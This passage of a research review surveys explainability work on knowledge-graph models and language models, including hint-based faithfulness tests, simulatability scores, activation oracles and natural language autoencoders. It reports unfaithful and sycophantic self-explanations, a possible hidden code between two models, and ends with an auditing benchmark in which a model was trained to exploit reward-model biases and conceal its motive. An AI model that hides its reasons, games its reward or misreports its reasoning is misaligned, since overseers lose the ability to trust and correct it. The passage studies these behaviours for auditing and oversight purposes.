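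Their method trains a small network to give each edge an importance between 0 and 1, based on the edge and the question. A graph neural network then answers the question using the weighted edges, and training increases the importance of edges that help it find the right answer. To keep the chosen edges connected, the method also simulates a random walk that repeatedly returns to the question's entity and to the model's top predicted answers. It then raises the importance of edges between frequently visited nodes and lowers that of the others. The final explanation contains the best edges, within a limit the user sets.

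During training, the answers come from a copy of the network that was itself trained on graphs with missing edges, because the original performs poorly on incomplete graphs. When Kubo and colleagues removed a random tenth of the edges from the NELL-995 benchmark, the original model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.13 (1 would mean that the right answer always came first). The copy's score fell only from 0.47 to 0.46. The final evaluation still uses the original model, so a low score may mean that the model performs poorly on small graphs, not that the explanation was bad.

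Connected explanations are easier to follow. In one example, the question was which words belong to the category "trademark", and the answer to be explained was the antacid Rolaids. PG-Explainer, an earlier method, chose 50 edges in 13 separate pieces, while RAW-Explainer chose a single connected piece. However, 50 edges are a lot to read even when they are connected.

Recommendation systems can use shorter paths, with customers and products as entities. For example, a shop might tell a customer that it suggested a novel because they liked another by the same author. Some systems choose the product by scoring such paths, so the path is part of the computation, while others choose it another way and look for a path afterwards.

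### Effect, length and benchmarks

Lonardi and colleagues point out that all these methods look for a set X of as few facts as possible with as large an effect Ψ(X) as possible. Ψ(X) is the answer's new rank minus its old rank when the method removes the facts, and the old rank minus the new one when the facts should be sufficient alone.

Using few facts can conflict with having a large effect on the prediction. If removing one fact lowers an answer from rank 1 to 16, and removing two lowers it to 31, the first explanation is shorter but the second has a larger effect. The methods also search different sets of facts. CRIAGE considers only facts with the same object as the prediction and returns one, while Kelpie considers facts about the subject and returns up to four.

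To compare the methods, Lonardi and colleagues trained an embedding model called ComplEx on FB15k-237 and chose 50 test facts that it ranked first. For each method, they removed the explanations of all 50 predictions at once and retrained the whole model.

| Method | Facts per explanation | Average drop in rank | Answers still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 80% |
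| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 78% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 96% |

Kelpie had the largest effect, but it also removed almost four times as many facts. With one fact per explanation, it did about as well as Data Poisoning. AnyBURL Explainer and CRIAGE had similar averages, but AnyBURL Explainer dislodged seven answers and CRIAGE only two. One large drop accounted for most of CRIAGE's average.

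At least 36 of the 50 answers stayed in first place without the removed facts, although researchers call those facts "necessary". Other facts probably supported the same answers. Some of the drops may even come from retraining itself, since the comparison doesn't include a model retrained with nothing removed.

Many papers report the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank, and this can change the order of the methods. Suppose two answers both start at rank 2. One method moves both to rank 3, and another moves only one, to rank 4. Each method causes a total drop of two places, but the mean reciprocal rank is 0.33 after the first and 0.38 after the second.

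The GRAINSACK software uses a language model in place of a person to measure simulatability. The language model predicts each answer of the model being explained, with and without the explanation. The explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The test is inexpensive to run, but if the language model already predicts the answer correctly without the explanation, the explanation can't score above 0, even if it would help a person.

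Barile and colleagues also include datasets with known explanations, to check whether the language model is a good substitute for people. In one, about French royal families, people rated how intuitive each explanation was. Two others are artificial graphs of university students and family trees, with rules written by hand. These rules show why a fact is true, but a model may have predicted it by a shortcut. An explanation method that correctly found the shortcut would disagree with the dataset.

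### A shared vocabulary for other models

Ontologies can also help explain models trained without a knowledge graph. Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a method that trains one small network per concept to estimate from a neural network's activations whether the concept is present. An explanation can then use the ontology's terms, so anyone who knows the ontology can understand it. Like other probes, these small networks may detect information that the model doesn't use.

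Another method approximates a loan model with a surrogate decision tree, giving priority to questions about general concepts in the ontology. People found these trees easier to understand than ordinary ones. But a surrogate's predictions may differ from the original model's, even if it uses familiar terms.

An ontology can also be used to adjust how detailed an explanation is. In an example from Confalonieri and Guizzardi, a model predicts an 89% risk of a heart attack, and the explanation for a doctor mentions asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping segment in a heart tracing. The patient's version replaces the number with "high risk" and the two findings with "high blood pressure", because their small ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of the two. This definition is medically wrong, since blood pressure is a separate measurement. A patient who read this version would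 think they had a condition that the model had not detected.

Matching data to concepts also takes a lot of work. Software can suggest matches with a general ontology, but people have to check and correct them. The ontology itself may need explaining to people outside the field.

### Did the path produce the answer?

A path from question to answer is weak evidence that the model relied on it, because such paths are easy to find. In FB15k-237, a large part of the graph is within four steps of any entity. A stronger test is to remove the path and check whether the answer changes.

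RAW-Explainer does well on this test, selecting edges that the model's predictions clearly depend on. On WN18RR, a graph of English words, the model's mean reciprocal rank was about 0.55 with the whole graph. Removing the 25 edges that RAW-Explainer selected for each question reduced it to 0.07, while removing 25 edges found by spreading outwards from the question reduced it only to 0.49.

It's less clear that the trained explainer learned much about the model's reasoning. Kubo and colleagues also tested how well the model answers when it receives only the selected edges, and compared their method with an untrained random walk:

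| Method on WN18RR | 25 edges | 100 edges | 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-Explainer | 0.455 | 0.499 | 0.521 |
| Random walk with the same settings | 0.457 | 0.498 | 0.521 |
| RAW-Explainer without predicted answers | 0.406 | 0.465 | 0.517 |

The random walk does almost exactly as well. Both methods start from the question and the model's top two predicted answers, and RAW-Explainer does worse without those answers. So part of its success comes from being given likely endpoints for the path. RAW-Explainer is also designed to support the true answer, even when the model predicted something else. That is useful for finding patterns in the graph, but it wouldn't explain a model's mistake.

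The same question arises when a language model justifies an answer with a path. A program can retrieve facts from a graph and put them in the prompt before the model answers, or search for a supporting path afterwards, in which case the path cannot have caused the answer. One way to test whether facts in the prompt influenced the answer is to change them. If the prompt places Turin in Norway and the model still answers that Emma is Italian, it probably relied on something it learned in training. If it answers "Norwegian", the path influenced the answer. Tests for other kinds of self-explanation follow the same logic.

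### Missing and false facts

A graph may lack a fact that a good explanation needs. If it doesn't link Turin to Italy, for example, no rule can use Emma's birthplace to predict her nationality. Lonardi and colleagues propose latent explanations, which can also use plausible facts missing from the graph. If a graph doesn't record that France borders Germany and Italy, adding these facts could strengthen the prediction that France is in Europe. The researchers want people to check the added facts, because a model that generates plausible triples will also generate some false ones.

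People can put false facts into a graph on purpose. Four of the five methods in the overview can also choose facts to add to change a prediction, so the same software can explain a model or attack it. If someone has wrongly recorded that Emma was born in Turin, a faithful explanation will include this error. The explanation would be a poor justification for calling her Italian, but it would show an editor which fact to correct.

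Even correct facts may not support the conclusion a reader draws from them. For example, a model may rank a drug higher as a treatment because the graph records that the drug interacts with another drug. Lonardi and colleagues stress that this fact explains the model's score, and that only laboratory experiments can show whether the interaction helps patients.

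## Language models' explanations of their own answers

Rules, causal diagrams and knowledge-graph paths usually come from a separate tool. With a language model, a user can instead ask the model why it gave an answer. Researchers call the reply a self-explanation. It is easy to produce and read, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, so its faithfulness has to be tested.

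### Imitated rationales, reasoning and later accounts

The first models that explained their answers in prose learned to do so by imitating people. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a dataset of people's written explanations of why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another, and trained models to write similar explanations. A year later, Camburu's group showed that a trivial change to the input could make such a model produce two contradictory explanations (recounted in Hase and Potts, 2026, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*).

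Current language models can explain their answers without special training. A model can write out steps before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning, or give reasons afterwards when someone asks, which is called a post-hoc account. Sun treats the two as separate forms of explanation, although the wording can be identical. For example, a language model that decides on loans might write "Her record is not clean and she has no guarantor" either before or after it refuses Ana.

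A language model generates each word based on the text before it, so written reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes before the answer. But reasoning that comes first may still have no influence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models interpreted the evidence in a question selectively, so that their reasoning led to an answer that something else in the prompt had already made likely.

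A well-written explanation is not evidence that a language model is describing how it reached its answer. Language models learn from human writing that includes reasons for almost every kind of decision, so the same model could write a good paragraph for refusing Ana and another for approving her. Ordinary training never compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. The explanation can still be faithful, because the model can draw on activations from earlier in the text while it writes.

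### Planted hints

A tester can create a known cause for a model's answer by adding a hint to an exam question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and running the model with and without it. If the model chooses B only when the hint is there, a faithful explanation has to mention the hint. If it chooses B either way, an explanation that attributes the answer to the hint is wrong.

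Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran this test on two Qwen models. They used exam hints, and also posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added. They asked each model to explain its answer. When the user's opinion had changed the verdict, Qwen3-8B mentioned that opinion 1% of the time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. When an exam hint had changed the answer, the rates were 9% and 38%.

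With exam hints, the larger model mentioned the hint in 38% of the cases where it had mattered and in 3% of those where it had not. The test contained equal numbers of both, so when the model mentioned the hint, there was a 93% chance that the hint had mattered. When the model didn't mention it, the chance was still 39%, so leaving a hint out of an explanation is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

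A more basic limit is that the test works only while hints still change answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect its signal to vanish as models become harder to sway. But the hints that Hase and Potts used for training still changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, on 35% of exam questions.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has deliberately introduced a bias. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

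### Editing a concept, or looking for it inside the model

Other tests change one concept in the input text, such as a patient's age, and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the model's new explanation should mention the age. But *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may have based its new answer on some other part of the edited text. Edits can also produce nonsense. Mayne and colleagues applied one published method to records of breast cancer patients and got medically inconsistent cases.

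A concept can also matter even if changing it does not change the answer. Taking away Ben's guarantor would not reverse his approval, so the test would classify the explanation "because he has a guarantor" as unfaithful.

NeuroFaith looks for the cited concept in the model's activations instead. Bhan and colleagues used questions that need an intermediate fact, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. To answer "Sweden" properly, a model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. The method has three steps:

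1. A second language model reads the explanation and extracts the intermediate fact it gives.
2. A tool that describes activations in words searches the relevant layers for that fact.
3. The explanation counts as faithful if the fact turns up in at least one place.

When an explanation contains several concepts, its score is the share of those concepts that the method finds important. In one example, a model answered correctly but gave the wrong linguist, Morris Halle, as the link, while its activations pointed to Noam Chomsky.

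| Model | Correct answers | Faithful explanations, when the answer was correct | Faithful explanations, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 7% | 48% | 58% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 17% | 61% | 55% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 22% | 69% | 60% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21% | 51% | 33% |

These models failed most of the questions, so the middle column describes a small minority of their answers. The percentages also depend on the search tool. If the tool misses Bergman, a faithful explanation fails the test. If it finds him, the model may still have reached its answer another way, just as a probe can detect information that a network never uses. A second version of the framework changes the concept in the activations and measures the effect on the answer, which is better evidence that the concept caused the answer.

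### Predicting what the model will do next

Simulatability can be measured without access to the model's activations. Suppose the loan model's explanation to Ana is "refused because the record is not clean". One observer sees only the refusal and guesses that the model will refuse everyone else. Another also sees the explanation and predicts that the model will approve exactly the applicants with a clean record.

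| Income | Record | Guarantor | Decision | "Refuse everyone" | "Approve a clean record" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | right | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | wrong | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | wrong | right |

The explanation raises the score from 2 of 7 to 4 of 7. The simulatability gain is the difference between the two accuracies:

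gain = A(with explanation) − A(without explanation)

Here it is 2/7. Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

For Ana's explanation this is (2/7) / (5/7), or 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

The explanation has a gain of 0.4 even though it omits the guarantor. Two of the three remaining errors involve applicants without a clean record who get the loan through a guarantor, and Ana could also get it that way. So an explanation can have a positive gain and still omit something that matters a great deal to the person concerned.

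The score also depends on the reader. If the explanation is "refused because the record is not clean and there is no guarantor", a reader who thinks both reasons are necessary for refusal will still get only 4 of 7 right, while one who thinks either is enough will get 6, which doubles the normalised gain to 0.8.

### A clear gain on tables of people

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Most questions described a person by a few features and asked for a yes or no, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer for a second record, first without the explanation and then with it.

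The second record came from the same dataset and differed from the first in at most two features. This keeps the test cases realistic but affects the score. The same limit would remove the one applicant in Ana's example who differs from her in all three features. Her explanation would then be right for 3 of the 6 remaining applicants, against a baseline of 2, and its normalised gain would fall from 0.4 to 0.25.

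Across 7,000 pairs of records, explanations made predictions of every model's answers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the most that explanations could achieve was 78% and they achieved 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

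Results varied widely around these averages, from 43% on a diabetes dataset to 6% on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether the car would continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

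In 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task. Concealed prejudice doesn't seem to be the main reason, because on an income-prediction task these failures were more common when education or occupation differed between the two records, but not when race, sex or age did.

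### No gain on surprising behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues got a different result with a different kind of question. They collected tens of thousands of prompts, mainly from real conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, though the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names seem to have caused the mistake, which appeared only once in 30 responses when the investigator renamed them a and b.

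Each investigation provides questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the response. An edit counts as a real cause if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it changed it by 15 at most. The researchers asked the two Qwen models to explain their own odd behaviour, and gave the explanations to five other models that had to tell real causes from false leads. (The paper's headline finding, that three tools for reading activations gave no help either, concerns another kind of explanation.)

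The ordinary models' explanations made no difference to any of the five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

Ana's example shows how the same explanation can improve one observer's predictions and worsen another's. It helped the naive observer predict two more applicants correctly. An observer who knows something about banks might guess, without any explanation, that the model approves applicants with at least two of the three advantages. That guess is right for 6 of the other 7 applicants and wrong for the one whose only advantage is a guarantor. If this observer reads that the record was the reason and switches to the record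 rule, the score drops from 6 to 4.

### Why the two results differ

Weaker predictors leave more room for improvement, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not state of the art. But this can't be the whole reason, because the ordinary Qwen explanations didn't help the weak predictors in the second experiment either. The Qwen family is also not an obvious cause, since its three best models had an average normalised gain of 34% on the tables.

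The tasks are the more likely cause, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. A patient described in a table has perhaps ten named features, so an explanation that mentions three of them and the direction of their effects covers much of what could change. In an open-ended prompt, any phrase might affect the answer. The second experiment also used behaviour selected because it had surprised an investigator. A model is most likely to give the obvious reason for its answer, and in these cases that reason was probably wrong more often than usual. Neither paper tested this explanation directly by running the same models and predictors on both kinds of task.

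For now, I would put some trust in a model's explanation of a routine classification and much less in its explanation of a strange mistake. Unfortunately, people are most likely to ask for an explanation after something strange happens.

### Do models know themselves better than others do?

A model's explanation can be helpful without drawing on self-knowledge, because another model that gave the same answer might produce an equally useful explanation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family.

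| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than an outsider's in every model family, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. Part of the advantage might come from the reasoning a model wrote before it answered, which outsiders didn't see. But the Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

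The effect is a small part of the total gain, since explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of it. Most of what a reader learns from a self-explanation could therefore also be learned from any capable model's explanation of the same case.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data to predict how one of the two responds to edited prompts. A model with inside information about itself should have learned to predict its own behaviour better than the other model could, but neither did. Li and colleagues had earlier found such an advantage in the same two models, using planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear when the behaviour is more varied.

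### Self-written reasons against measured influence

A researcher can measure which parts of the input affected a model's answer and describe them in a sentence, instead of asking the model for its reasons. Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two approaches in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The MExGen method altered parts of each passage to find the sentences and words that most influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

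| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| Influential sentence with influential words | 8 to 9 |
| Account written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Measured influences, rewritten fluently by a language model | about 2 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

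Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of the quoted sentence. The rewritten version was nicer to read, but the predictor apparently got more information from the clumsy template.

The written reasoning's lead is harder to interpret. In one case, the reasoning noted that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine and no Eastern one. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. But the reasoning had mainly stated a fact about the passage, which would help predict any careful reader's answer. Hong and Roth checked this by using one model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning gave a gain of 24 points in predicting Llama itself and an average gain of 18 in predicting the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit had little to do with Llama in particular.

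### What people gain

Almost all of these experiments used language models as the readers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also recruited 28 people. The participants saw a yes/no question that requires general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They then made the prediction again with GPT-4's explanation.

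Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Two more correct predictions in a hundred don't justify that much extra confidence, though the paper presents the result as a benefit for human users. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the question a second time, since the explanation always came second. Explanations did help when the follow-up question depended on a criterion that the explanation had stated.

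Participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the next answer.

In the same study, the explanations helped language models much more than they helped people. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, and it made little difference whether GPT-4 and the other models gave their explanations before or after answering. On the questions that people also saw, the model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with around 50% expected by chance. A gain for a language model reading the explanations is therefore weak evidence that people will gain too.

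### Training models to explain themselves better

Simulatability can also serve as a training goal. Hase and Potts run a model on a question with and without a hint. Another model reads the reasoning from the run with the hint and tries to predict the answer from the run without it. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state what effect the hint had. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that didn't less likely. It rewards the model only for reporting the influence of hints accurately, not for ignoring them.

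Their score has to penalise silence and false confessions alike, so they use

score = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influential hints that the predictor detects from the reasoning. A recall of 12% with no false alarms gives a score of √0.12, or 35%. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A predictor given only the answers did about as well as before training, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

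In one test question, a woman had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the user added that they saw nothing wrong with it. Before training, the model agreed with the user and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it still agreed, but its reasoning stated that most people would find her behaviour unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to the user's view. The response was just as sycophantic as before, but a reader could now see this from the reasoning.

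The improvement was mostly limited to hints in favour of an option. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on these hints, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on general follow-up questions, chosen so that the behaviour would be surprising to the predicting model. The total gain in accuracy was about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on one kind of question didn't improve results on the other.

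Karvonen and colleagues went in the opposite direction, by training on varied behaviour and testing on hints:

| Model and training | Credits the user's opinion when it mattered | When it didn't | Credits an exam hint when it mattered | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
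| Qwen3.5-397B, after | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

The small model learned to say that the hint had affected its answer almost regardless of whether it had, which is no more informative than its earlier failure to mention the hint. The large model learned to distinguish the cases, but in many of them it wrongly said that the hint had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also trained versions of both models to answer only yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. On the same hints, the small model was then right about 76% of the time, compared with 51% with open explanations. The large model was right about 64% of the time, compared with 68%, because it rarely answered yes. So only the small model was clearly better at judging a cause proposed by someone else than at finding one itself.

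### How far developers rely on written reasoning

Developers read their models' reasoning to look for deception and other unsafe behaviour, so these results are also relevant to safety reports. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, Anthropic conceded that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, describe how that report and the June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 use tools that read activations. These tools are used to detect what a model may leave out of its text, such as a suspicion that it is being tested or thoughts about how its work will be graded. The reports hedge most of these findings because there is no independent way to confirm them. Anthropic's use of such tools suggests that it does not regard written reasoning as a complete record.

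The positive results also come from situations with no apparent incentive for the models to hide anything. Safety reviewers need to know whether explanations remain informative when a false one would benefit the model, but Mayne and colleagues leave this question open.

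## Translating a model's internal states into words

A self-explanation contains only what a language model writes about itself. Researchers can also train another program to describe the model's activations in English. These descriptions are just as easy to read but hard to check, because nobody has a correct translation to compare them with.

### Labels for single neurons

The first automated descriptions covered one neuron at a time. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model read the texts that most activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and write a short label for what those texts had in common. They scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. Researchers later labelled the features of sparse autoencoders in a similar way.

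Suppose a neuron is active in texts about late payment, and in the test sample those texts happen to be exactly the letters from banks. The labels "late payment" and "letters from banks" would get the same score, but the second would fail to predict the neuron's activity on a novel about a tenant who owes rent. As Šekrst and Geld note, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score cannot distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely tends to occur with it.

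### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues make theirs from copies of the model under study. They run the original model on a text, such as a film review, and record its activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, and a placeholder for each recorded activation. As the oracle processes a placeholder, the researchers scale the recorded activation to the length of the oracle's own activation and add the two.

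Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds, and knew the answers because they had the text. Some examples were questions about the model's instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, and others were yes/no questions about the text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) still takes at least five eighths of its training answers directly from text.

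The aim is to learn things that the text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 models from earlier research, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that did not use the model's internal states did better than the oracle.

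Activation oracles are often wrong, and they answer even when uncertain because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of some oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

### Do the answers go beyond the input text?

An oracle that only reports the content of the model's input text is of little use, since the researcher can read the same text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools also convey privileged information, meaning information that is available inside a model but not from its inputs and outputs. They used factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses, and gave a control model the original text instead of the activations.

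| Method | Receives activations | Correct, Llama 3.1 | Correct, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT, an oracle with narrower training | yes | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which uses an untrained copy | yes | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model with the text | no | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage, so good results on these questions are not evidence that a tool extracts information beyond what the input text provides. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks, so an oracle could succeed by reconstructing the input and answering from its own general knowledge.

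To rule this out, the researchers taught the target model facts about invented people. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the names, as when someone with a typically Italian name came from Italy. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the names, and to 0% when they used made-up countries.

In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer (the model that writes the descriptions) learned the made-up facts. An accurate reading of the target's activations would have scored zero, but LIT gave the made-up answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But the target had never seen those answers, so even the guesses came from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

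Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts on their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy was about 14% for the openly available models, compared with 5% without oracle training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 35%. The names gave no clue to the answers, so these oracles extracted some privileged information. They were still wrong most of the time, possibly in part because of the target models, which did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes or no.

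### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, for learning to explain activations without known correct explanations. It uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. If the prediction closely matches the original activation, the text carried much of the information in it.

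The activation replaces a word in a fixed prompt to the verbalizer, which asks for four or five short descriptive snippets. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the snippets. A final linear step then converts the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and summarized its guesses about which features a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce such a summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activation from the summary.

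Reinforcement learning then improves both copies together:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate ĥ.
3. Each description earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², so a smaller error earns more, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the best ones.
4. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

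The reward does not depend on whether the text is readable English, so the two copies could settle on a code that only they can use. Some early runs without a warm start ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added one. To keep the text readable during reinforcement learning, they also penalize the verbalizer for moving its next-word probabilities away from those it had after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

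They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many activations. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the trained reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of training steps increased the FVE by roughly the same amount.

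The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the rise from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The trained verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every word of a long transcript is impractical.

### A rhyme and a wrong language

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this activation influenced the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version of the description and added the scaled difference to the original activation.

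When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were strange, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". A stricter version, which replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

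The descriptions also helped to explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the verbalizer mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" in the user's text, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever any other foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

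### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers planted a motive. They trained the model on documents about a fictitious study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it showed in its report that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

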